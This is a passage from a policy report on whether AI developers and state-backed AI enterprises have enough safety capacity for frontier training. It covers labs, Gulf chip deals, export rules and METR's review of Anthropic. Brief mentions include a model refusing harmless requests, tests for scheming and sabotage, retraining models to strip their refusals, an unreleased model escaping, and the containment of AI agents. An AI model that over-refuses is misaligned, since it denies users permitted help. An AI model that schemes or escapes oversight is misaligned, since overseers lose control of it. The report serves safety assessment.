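V4 Pro handled the standard harmful requests as well as the other eight models, but its adversarial score was the lowest by 18 points. The figures come from a competitor, and a model can also be too cautious, as Claude Fable 5 was with the harmless requests, but they still suggest that the poor grade reflects more than secrecy. Whether DeepSeek tested for dangerous abilities before releasing the weights matters more, because anyone who downloads V4 Pro can train away its refusals. The index's reviewers found little of substance about such testing.

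Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the French company Mistral in April 2023. It released its first model five months later, noting that the model had no moderation mechanisms. Releasing it without them was a reasonable risk, because a model with only 7 billion parameters could do little that a search engine could not. Mistral joined the Seoul commitments in 2024 and so promised to publish a safety framework, but the institute had found none by June 2026. The company has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have given European officials an unpublished framework.

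Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that with open weights, "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the safeguards they need, while outsiders can examine the model. Customers can add filters, but a criminal who downloads the model will not. Only the developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and those tests matter more when the weights are open, because the developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

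DeepSeek and Mistral were young companies, but they had talented researchers and built strong models within about two years. Writing a whistleblowing policy is not difficult, unlike testing for dangerous abilities, so inexperience cannot explain why neither company had published one after three years. Chinese expectations about disclosure may be part of the reason at DeepSeek, while the leaders' views are a more likely reason at Mistral.

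### The newest laboratories

The index does not cover Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence or Reflection AI, so their own publications are the main evidence.

Thinking Machines Lab started with relevant experience. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* names five co-founders, all from OpenAI, one of whom had been a vice-president of research focused on safety. Three of the five left within a year of the company's public launch in February 2025.

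The company released Inkling, its first open-weight model, in July 2026. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. The card summarises the company's tests for dangerous capabilities but gives no figures for them.

A longer account followed about two weeks later in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company tested Inkling and a smaller version in three ways:

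- Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could put that knowledge to use.
- Four outside organisations got early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
- Staff retrained copies of the models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests for weapons and hacking.

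The retraining was the most valuable step because it measured what a criminal could get from the models after removing their safeguards. None of the tests showed a material risk beyond that of existing open models.

This work compares well with xAI's first year and a half. It also undermines Mistral's argument, because Thinking Machines tested its weights before releasing them openly. But if models are compared only with their competitors, the standard can fall over time. If every developer releases a model slightly more dangerous than the last one, each can truthfully call the added risk small while the total risk keeps growing.

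Inkling's training run was also modest compared with what the company will soon be able to do. A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters a model uses at each step by the number of tokens (word fragments or similar pieces of data) in its training data, and then by six. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters at a time, and it trained on 45 trillion tokens:

- 6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

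That is about a ninth of the threshold in the American state laws and roughly equal to the EU's, so state law probably didn't require Thinking Machines to do this testing. On the assumptions used earlier for a gigawatt site, the compute it expects from early 2027 could repeat the run in about six hours.

The company acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. It has promised a more detailed framework with criteria for access and conditions for stopping, but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. It has also not disclosed how many people work on safety or who can stop a release, though it was hiring for its safety team in the summer. In August it began offering outside researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety work on open models, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The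 grants may produce useful research, but they do not add safety staff at the company. An investor or supplier could reasonably ask for the promised framework before the first chips arrive.

Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, makes the strongest safety promise of any new laboratory and has published the least to support it. It plans to make its models more capable as fast as it can while keeping its safety work ahead of them. No safety framework, test results or safety staff numbers appear to be public.

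The company has a reasonable defence, since it has no confirmed public model and therefore no users to protect or release to document. Its founders would also argue that safety is the whole company's work. But an unreleased model can still escape or be stolen, and these risks grow with compute. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment and access to Vera Rubin systems that would increase the company's compute tenfold.

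Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had just over 50 employees and $7 billion in funding, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia. The 27-person minimum roster would require about half of those employees. Citing an investor, Globes also expected a first model within days, but no launch appears to have followed.

Nvidia had "rare access" to the laboratory's research before it invested, so the laboratory can let outsiders examine its work when it wants something from them. Nvidia also profits from selling chips to the laboratory, and the announcement mentions no examination of security or emergency procedures. Another investor with the same access could ask to see both.

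Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models. It promised at the time to assess its models' capabilities and risks before releasing them. An outsider could not tell from that promise alone who runs the tests or what result would stop a release, though the company may have published more since.

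## State-owned and state-backed AI enterprises

Governments have founded AI companies too. A company backed by a sovereign wealth fund can order frontier-scale compute before it has a product, customers or a safety team. How much safety capacity it needs depends on what it does with the chips.

### Landlord, trainer or regulator's partner

A state enterprise may rent data centres to foreign developers, train its own models, or help its government test and regulate AI. Many do more than one, and their announcements seldom distinguish between these roles.

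| Role | What the enterprise does | Safety capacity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Builds and powers data centres for foreign developers | Guards, vetted technicians, checks on customers, fast warnings to tenants, a way to cut a customer off |
| Trainer | Trains and releases its own models | Testers, safeguards, incident response, security for its weights, someone who can stop a run |
| Regulator's partner | Tests models or drafts standards for the government | Skilled testers, safe handling of other companies' models, independence from the companies it helps to judge |

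A state enterprise that rents out data centres can quickly start training its own models if it owns the chips, because they stay when a tenant leaves. Any assessment of such an enterprise should therefore establish who owns the chips as well as the building.

The role of regulator's partner is hard to combine with the other two. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He also chairs MGX, a state-backed AI investor, and the council that has overseen the emirate's AI policy since 2024. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, as well as the sovereign wealth fund that set it up and the government's data and AI authority. These links could help in an emergency, since the companies can reach the top of government quickly. But an official who found a serious fault in one of their models would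 have to report it to someone with a strong interest in the company's success.

### Humain: big plans and a small start

Saudi Arabia's crown prince launched Humain in May 2025 as a company of the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund. Aramco, the state oil company, now has a 49% stake in Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

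Humain plans far more computing capacity than it has installed. It plans more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia and says the work is on schedule despite this year's war with Iran, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. In November 2025 it announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and develop data centres with xAI, including a 500-megawatt site, according to a wire report carried by the American radio station KFGO.

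By September 2026 Humain was serving customers on some AMD chips. AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Humain's 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia, announced in October, has two phases. According to EconoTimes, citing The National, the first is 14 megawatts with about 6,000 chips and the second is 70 megawatts with about 21,000. The unnamed American customer mentioned earlier will take its 50 megawatts from the second phase in mid-2027, if the parties reach final agreements.

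That leaves at most 34 megawatts, or roughly 12,000 chips, for Humain and its cloud customers. On the assumptions used earlier for a gigawatt site, those chips would need about 96 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. Humain could therefore train a model at that threshold in 2027, but only by turning away almost all its cloud customers for three months.

In November 2026 Humain also signed two loan agreements with a Saudi state infrastructure fund, worth up to $667 million (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). According to Nexithon Technologies, $293 million is for chips that need about 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could support 1 gigawatt. The power connections would support 40 times as much computing as those chips provide. Building the grid first is a patient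 way to invest, and it gives Humain time to recruit a safety team before most of the chips arrive.

Humain does not appear to have published a safety framework, and the number of its safety staff is not public. Given its current models, this is not yet urgent. Its best-known model, ALLaM, began at the government's data and AI authority and specialises in Arabic. The version Humain released in August 2025 has 34 billion parameters. Even if Humain had trained it on 10 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, or 2% of the American threshold. A model of that size from 2025 is far behind today's frontier.

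### G42, MGX and Stargate UAE

G42 is older, dating from 2018, and it has done more to prepare on paper.

| | Humain | G42 | MGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2025 | 2018 | 2024 |
| Who controls it | Saudi state | Sheikh Tahnoun | Chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun |
| Main roles | Landlord and trainer | Landlord and trainer | Investor |
| Nvidia chips approved in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | Up to 35,000 | – |
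| Known capacity | Some AMD chips in use | First 200 MW of Stargate UAE due in 2026 | – |
| Best-known models | ALLaM | Jais | – |
| Published safety framework | None apparent | Yes, February 2025 | – |

MGX provides money but does not train models, so it needs no testers of its own. It has invested in OpenAI and xAI and was considering a multi-billion-dollar deal for a data-centre operator, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX weighs multi-billion deal for data centre operator DayOne*.

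G42's main project is a 5-gigawatt campus for American and Emirati use, which the two countries' presidents launched in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. In late October, G42 still expected to have the first 200 megawatts running by the end of 2026 (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). On the earlier assumptions, 200 megawatts could power 10^26 FLOP of computation in under 12 days.

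G42 is a landlord at this site, so OpenAI has to test whatever it trains or runs there. G42 is responsible for protecting the site, which has become harder because Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in April. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The first phase will probably go ahead with extra protection, while the other 4 gigawatts will probably go to sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

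Missile defence is one of the clearest advantages of a state partner, because no start-up could arrange interceptors for its data centre. However, spreading the campus out to protect it from missiles may make theft easier, unless the tenant limits which sites hold its most valuable models. RAND recommends keeping model weights in a few closely watched places, and a developer that serves one model from ten sites needs a copy at each.

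A developer that rents computing power from a state-backed company also has to protect its model weights from that company. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, and the higher security levels on RAND's scale are meant to stop intelligence agencies. Nothing public suggests that G42 has tried to obtain a tenant's weights. But a tenant that plans for attacks by foreign states has to include the UAE, whose technicians repair its machines.

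### G42's framework

G42 joined the Seoul safety commitments in 2024 and published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, six months before xAI finished its own. The framework covers two dangers, help with biological weapons and hacking. It sets out several levels of protection for released models and several levels of security for their weights. G42 promises to pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the security level the model needs.

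That promise is firmer than some that the leading laboratories now make. Other parts are weaker. The framework lets G42 presume a model is safe enough if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another company's model that testers have found to be below the danger threshold. This saves effort for a developer well behind the frontier, but a model can be average on public benchmarks and unusually good at one dangerous task. G42's senior staff make up the board that applies the framework, so nobody outside the company has to agree before it continues.

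The framework has hardly been needed so far. G42's Arabic-focused Jais models have up to 70 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the largest current models. The risk would rise if G42 used its 35,000 approved chips to train one model. The chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days.

G42 also supports open models. It joined an alliance that Nvidia started to promote them, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). If G42 releases a frontier model openly, its weight security levels will no longer matter for that model.

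### What the United States requires

Both Gulf states depend on American chips, so the US government could set safety conditions that neither state has set for itself. On November 19, 2025, it approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of G42 and Humain (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The statement did not list the requirements, and the department was still discussing them with the companies when it announced the approvals.

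The rules for the two countries have since diverged. In July 2026 the department moved the UAE into a group of trusted countries (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). Saudi Arabia is not in that group, and another rule in November restored licence requirements for a set of countries that includes it.

| Who wants the chips | Licence needed in December 2026? | Main limit |
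|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No | State-owned corporations do not qualify as agencies |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | Approval ends on April 6, 2027 |
| OpenAI, xAI and six other American companies in the UAE | No | Existing bans on certain users and uses still apply |
| MGX | Yes | The department intends to review applications favourably |
| Humain | Yes | Security and reporting conditions |

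G42 and Core42 had 270 days from the start of the July rule to become American companies. If they do not, they must apply again to keep their approval. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Selling a minority of the shares would leave Sheikh Tahnoun in control, but it would give American shareholders a reason to ask questions, which few outsiders are in a position to do now.

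The most detailed conditions cover who may use the chips, and are meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, The Straits Times reports. Exporters already needed a licence to supply chips for any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). The rule that took effect on November 19 also covers remote access. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that the exporter knows will provide "significant" computing power to such companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

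The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100, that is about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. That many would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the limit is far below what a Chinese customer would need to train a frontier model in a Gulf data centre. The rule also counts linked data centres together, so a landlord can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings.

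### How officials check, and what critics doubt

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, said it would monitor G42 and Humain continuously. It also has an export control officer's post in the UAE. An officer can count the chips in a building, but finding out who is using them from another country is harder, because a Chinese company can rent them through a subsidiary or an intermediary, and the best evidence is the data centre operator's own records. When the United States set conditions for some chip sales to China in January 2026, it published them, including a requirement to screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register). Without a similar list for G42 and Humain, outsiders cannot tell what the inspectors look for.

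The short review period is another concern. When an Emirati company asks for approval to receive chips without a licence, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Anthropic's security drive took months, even with its own engineers doing the work. In 30 days, officials would have to rely largely on documents or on what they already knew about the applicant.

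Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, immediately objected to the July rule. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) quotes her as saying that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and that officials had reportedly worried about technology reaching China. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the rule ends debate about G42 within the administration, since officials no longer argue over each licence. The UAE is the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the international export-control agreements.

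Warren is a political opponent of the president, and a conflict of interest does not prove that any chips have been diverted. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security. Core42 is one of the two Emirati companies that benefit most from the change, but his argument has merit if licence-free access keeps the UAE on American equipment, which American officials can inspect and stop supplying.

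For safety capacity, the more important weakness is that the July rule does not require G42 to test its models for dangerous capabilities, follow its framework or report a model that misbehaves. A company could have every chip in place, serve no Chinese customers and pass every inspection, yet still train a dangerous model without testing it. The November rule also formally removed an unenforced control on exporting model weights. The United States could add safety conditions to any renewal of G42's approval, which expires in April, or to Humain's next licence, and neither company could easily find as many good chips elsewhere.

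### The UAE's reactors and its data centres

The UAE has already built one hazardous industry, nuclear power, slowly. It followed an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approach in which a country first studies whether it wants nuclear power, then prepares to invite bids, and then builds its first plant. At each step, the country checks its progress on 19 issues, including staff, laws and emergency planning. The IAEA allows 10 to 15 years for the whole process.

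| Step | First reactor at Barakah | AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| Government publishes its plan | April 2008 | May 2025 |
| Independent regulator begins work | 2009 | None apparent for frontier AI |
| Construction starts | July 2012 | 2025 |
| Builders finish the first unit | March 2018 | First 200 MW due in 2026 |
| Regulator licenses operation | February 2020 | No such step |
| First unit starts | August 2020 | Due in 2026 |

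The campus may take less than 20 months to open its first phase, while the reactor took more than 12 years from plan to start and eight years from the start of construction.

The UAE had planned to start the reactor in 2017, but it stood finished for 29 months before it ran. The owner postponed the start partly so that operators could finish their training and act on the findings of outside reviews. The project also had technical problems, including voids in the concrete of some containment buildings, so training may not explain the whole delay. Still, the reactor was ready before its operators were, which is a capacity lag, and the regulator did not let the owner start it until it was satisfied with both.

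The UAE hired a former senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the first director general of its nuclear regulator and recruited experienced inspectors from abroad. An AI regulator could recruit in the same way, though it would be competing with AI laboratories for a few hundred people.

The comparison fails in several ways. The reactor was a South Korean design, a similar plant was under construction in South Korea, and the rules for it could stay much the same for decades. A rule about AI models may be out of date in a year, and after 12 years of preparation, the models a country had prepared for would no longer exist. Stolen or openly released weights can also be used to do harm anywhere, while most of the harm from a reactor accident falls on the surrounding region.

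Waiting is also relatively worse for an AI company. A reactor can run for about 60 years, so 29 months is 4% of its life. If AI chips last five years, the same wait would use up almost half of theirs. This is a good reason to prepare the staff before the chips arrive, because a regulator that finds a company unready afterwards will face great pressure to let it start anyway.

Much of the campus also needs no equivalent of a reactor licence, because G42 is hosting OpenAI's models there, not training its own. A closer equivalent would be an outside check before G42 starts its first training run above 10^26 FLOP. The reviewer would confirm that G42's testers are in place, its weights are secure and the person on duty can stop the run. With preparation, the check might take weeks.

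The nuclear programme also had outside supervision. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel in return for American nuclear cooperation, and IAEA inspectors check that it does neither. The chip rules are a similar bargain over access to technology, but they have no international inspectors and no agreed standard for safe operation.

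### China Telecom

China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, trains its own models and takes part in AI policy work. It trained TeleChat2, a 115-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on Chinese-made chips with about 10 trillion tokens of data. The rule of thumb gives an estimate of 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. TeleChat2 was not a frontier model even in 2024. But the company owns large data centres and has the state's backing, so a shortage of advanced chips probably limits it more than a shortage of money.

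China Telecom and the other two big state-owned telephone companies contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The document recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping a way to shut a system down. It does not represent the position of any contributing organisation, and China Telecom does not appear to have published thresholds of its own. Being listed as a contributor therefore shows little more than that the company has staff who follow the subject.

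The same document assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment uses public information and leaves out military AI, so it may miss secret testing centres. It still suggests that many governments have set up oversight offices before hiring people to test AI systems, much like a new company that has a safety framework but no safety team.

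In China, the state body that owns the telephone companies is separate from the main internet regulator. This is better than having one person chair both the company and the policy council, although both Chinese bodies answer to the same party leadership.

### A government-run frontier project

Some people want the United States government to build frontier AI itself. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (AI that can match people at almost any mental task). One argument for such a project is that the government could protect model weights better than companies can. Centralising the work could also end the race between American companies, though it might make the race with China worse.

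Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should do this. Drawing on interviews with experts, she proposes seven features that would make such a project less dangerous:

- rules for passing warnings up to the project's leaders
- procedures for pausing, which both technical staff and leaders could start
- a board of technical experts whose decisions are binding
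- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe
- a division that follows rival countries' progress and plans for crises
- a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- limits on how far AI may automate the research

Most of the first four would suit a private laboratory too. Her proposal for warnings is the most detailed. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every three months, and also whenever computing power had grown by a set factor or a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, so that leaders had time to think.

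The regular reports would not be enough for a gigawatt site. A 90-day run there would pass 10^26 FLOP on the third day, and its total would then double five times, on about days 5, 9, 19, 37 and 74. A quarterly report might arrive only after the run had ended. OpenAI's framework at the time required new tests at every doubling of compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks would each have required only two more rounds of tests after the third day.

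For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a channel for dissent in which employees can stay anonymous while a representative argues their case until somebody resolves the concern.

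The binding board is the most important feature and the hardest to achieve. Congress would have to give it the legal power to block the training of a new model. A president who had promised to beat China to AGI would have a strong incentive to appoint members who rarely used that power. Secrecy would make this worse, because journalists, shareholders and competitors could not see what the board had approved. Congress could reduce the problem by giving members long fixed terms and requiring classified reports to its own committees, although those committees might also want to beat China.

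### Security services, patience and independence

A state's security services can vet employees in ways that companies legally cannot, track foreign spies and defend a building against missiles. New developers find these protections the hardest to buy, so a state enterprise could in principle reach a high security level sooner than a start-up. It would still need its own engineers to control access to the model weights and contain its AI agents. The security services might also want to use the models for surveillance or hacking, which would give them a reason to oppose limits on the models.

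A state can also wait for returns. Humain's loan for a gigawatt of power connections and the 29 months at Barakah both show a willingness to spend money years before it earns anything. But political leaders also like early results, and Stargate UAE's first deadline came within 20 months of its launch. A state has the money to leave chips idle while a safety team trains, but whether it does so depends on how much its leaders have promised in public.

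State enterprises are weakest on independent oversight. Outside scrutiny seems to have improved xAI's safety work in 2026. Humain and G42 face less scrutiny at home, and no public decision about one of their models is comparable to the regulator's delay at Barakah. Their foreign partners can provide some oversight. Nvidia and AMD can put safety terms in supply contracts, American officials can add them to licences, and tenants such as OpenAI can insist on inspecting the buildings. But all of them profit from the relationship or have political reasons to protect it, so an independent tester with a published mandate would be better.

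## How to judge an organisation's readiness from outside

Outsiders rarely see a company's duty rota or who can log in to its cluster. But investors, chip suppliers and licensing officials all have something the company wants, so they can ask for what they cannot find. The procedure below uses public evidence first and turns to the company for the rest:

1. Date the compute.
2. List the safety capacity due by that date.
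3. Collect the public evidence.
4. Ask the company for what is missing.
5. Decide.

### Evidence at each step

| Step | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date the compute | A lease with a delivery date, a power permit, satellite images of cooling equipment | The company's own target | A "partnership" with no site or date |
| List what is due | A contract that says who will train on the chips, and on how many | Interviews and job adverts about future models | The total megawatts of a landlord or parent company |
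| Collect public evidence | Outside testers' results, published on release day | Staff estimates, index scores, a well-written framework | Statements that safety is a core value |
| Ask for what is missing | A drill that the judge watches, raw logs, a private talk with a tester | A written answer from an executive | A promise to answer later |
| Decide | A milestone the company has met in front of a witness | A promise with a date and a penalty | A promise with neither |

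A developer needs to be ready by the day it can first train a frontier model, which comes well before the whole site is complete. On the assumptions used earlier for a gigawatt site, 77 megawatts can perform 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, so the deadline for a gigawatt project is the day the first thirteenth of its capacity starts running. If the developer rents, only the developer or the landlord can supply that date.

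The list of what is due comes from counting backwards. Using the durations from earlier sections:

- A year before the deadline, the company makes an offer to its safety lead and starts cutting access to its weights.
- Six months before, all its weights are in a few monitored stores, and testers are building the tests its framework will rely on.
- Three months before, it publishes the framework, including the results that would stop a run, and an outside team tries to break in.
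- One month before, it holds a surprise drill in which the person on duty pauses a small training run.
- On the day, it has filled the minimum roster.

A landlord needs a shorter list, and so does a developer whose models are far behind the frontier.

Missing documents need careful handling at the third step, because when a document is easy to produce, its absence is stronger evidence than its presence. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of well-prepared developers publish a model card on release day, and 50% of badly prepared ones do too. A card published on time would raise the probability that a developer is well prepared from 50% to only 64%, while a missing card would lower it to 17%.

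At the fourth step, the most useful questions are those whose answers are hard to rehearse. A judge can ask the founder and the most junior tester, separately, what result would stop the current run. If they give different answers, the staff are not using the framework. The judge can also ask what problem the safety team last found and what the company changed because of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that any developer could report: how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

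Four things matter most for the decision, because no company can buy them in the last week:

- someone on duty who can pause a training run without asking permission
- testers who finished testing the company's last model before its release
- model weights in a few monitored places
- someone outside the training team who must agree before a paused run restarts

A developer gets a poor result if it cannot show that all four work after a fair chance to answer. Until someone has asked, the right verdict is "unproven". People with no leverage, such as journalists, usually cannot get past that verdict. A job applicant can learn a little more by asking to speak to a tester before accepting the offer.

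### Seven instruments

| Instrument | What it can show | Typical delay | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Jobs the company wants to fill, and jobs that stay empty | Days | Advertise safety jobs and never fill them |
| Departures | Loss of people who know the systems | Days for the news, often months for the reason | Pay leavers to keep quiet |
| Model cards compared with release dates | Whether the company wrote up its tests before release | None | Publish a thin card, or call the launch an experiment |
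| Securities filings | Costs, lawsuits, big contracts, who controls the company | Up to two years | Describe bad news in general terms |
| Transparency Index | How much a company discloses | Up to a year | Disclose a lot about easy subjects |
| Outside testing | What a model can do and sometimes how the company works | Weeks or months | Limit access, redact findings |
| Site visits | Guards, chips, who is on shift | None | Prepare for an announced visit |

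Job postings reveal more about how a company plans to work than about whether it is safe. In March 2026, xAI had 27 openings for training-data labellers, which suggested to Denain and Hutcheson that it kept this work in-house while its competitors outsourced it. An outside assessor could likewise look for postings for a night-shift incident commander, since companies don't advertise that job just for appearances.

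Where people go after leaving an organisation is a clue to why they left. In January 2026, Thinking Machines Lab announced that it had parted with its chief technology officer. Less than an hour later, OpenAI said that he and another co-founder were returning to work there, Axios reported. A return to a former employer looks more like a better offer than a protest about safety. Outside observers should worry more about departures of testers and security staff, which seldom make the news.

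Comparing the date of a model card with the model's release date is the easiest of the seven checks, and one of the hardest to fake afterwards if someone saves a copy of the page on release day. But a late card is only a warning sign, because an organisation with enough testers can still publish late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before its model card, and few people would say that Google lacked testers.

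Securities filings are reliable about what they include, since investors can sue over false statements. But they can leave out most of what someone needs to know to judge safety, as SpaceX's did about xAI's staff. Most new laboratories are private and file nothing comparable.

The best-known measure of openness is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs with colleagues at MIT and Princeton. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The mean score was 41, down 17 points in a year, though part of the fall came from stricter indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14.

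IBM leads the index but does not train frontier models, which shows the index's limit as a measure of readiness. A company can score well by documenting its training data and its customers' uses without having anyone who can stop a training run. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses also scored higher, probably because business customers ask for documents. The index is more useful for planning the fourth step, because a score of 14 tells a judge that almost all the information will have to come from the company itself.

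Companies are also cooperating less. Only 30% of those that Stanford CRFM contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, which had prepared its own report in 2024. Mistral also stopped preparing one, and its score fell by 37 points. An outsider cannot tell how much of that fall is due to greater secrecy and how much to Mistral no longer preparing the report.

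A site visit can settle questions that no document can, such as whether anyone in the control room is alert. Visitors can inspect the physical security, but they will learn little about the software, including how many people can copy the model weights. The assessor should arrive at night, at short notice, and ask the person on duty to show how to pause the cluster.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

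Outside testing can mean a few days with a finished model or months inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, is one of the fullest examples of the second kind.

METR's study of Anthropic was small by the standards of the industry. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. At $1 million per person per year, that staff time would cost about $530,000, the price of 36 minutes of computing time on a gigawatt site. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

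Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Faster progress makes any lag in capacity more dangerous. If a company needs six months to train its testers, and its models now advance as far in six months as they used to in a year, the testers will start work on a model that has advanced twice as far as they had planned for.

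METR had information that the public did not, including how good the unreleased models were and when most employees got access to each model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could attribute the recent jump to one unusually strong model. That explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, calls the date when most employees got access one of the most useful in the assessment. Anyone who relies on release dates instead will put the start of internal deployment too late.

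Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

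An earlier review, METR (2026), found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It judged the report's evidence too weak to support the conclusion that the risk was very low, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. Staff surveys are unreliable in any case. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, six times METR's figure for the company's progress.

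The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods are improving, details of what might slow progress, and forecasts for future models. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

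A different omission matters more for judging readiness. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team shows why an outsider would want to know how the compute was divided. Dropping the check leaves that question open, though it doesn't prove that the result would have been bad.

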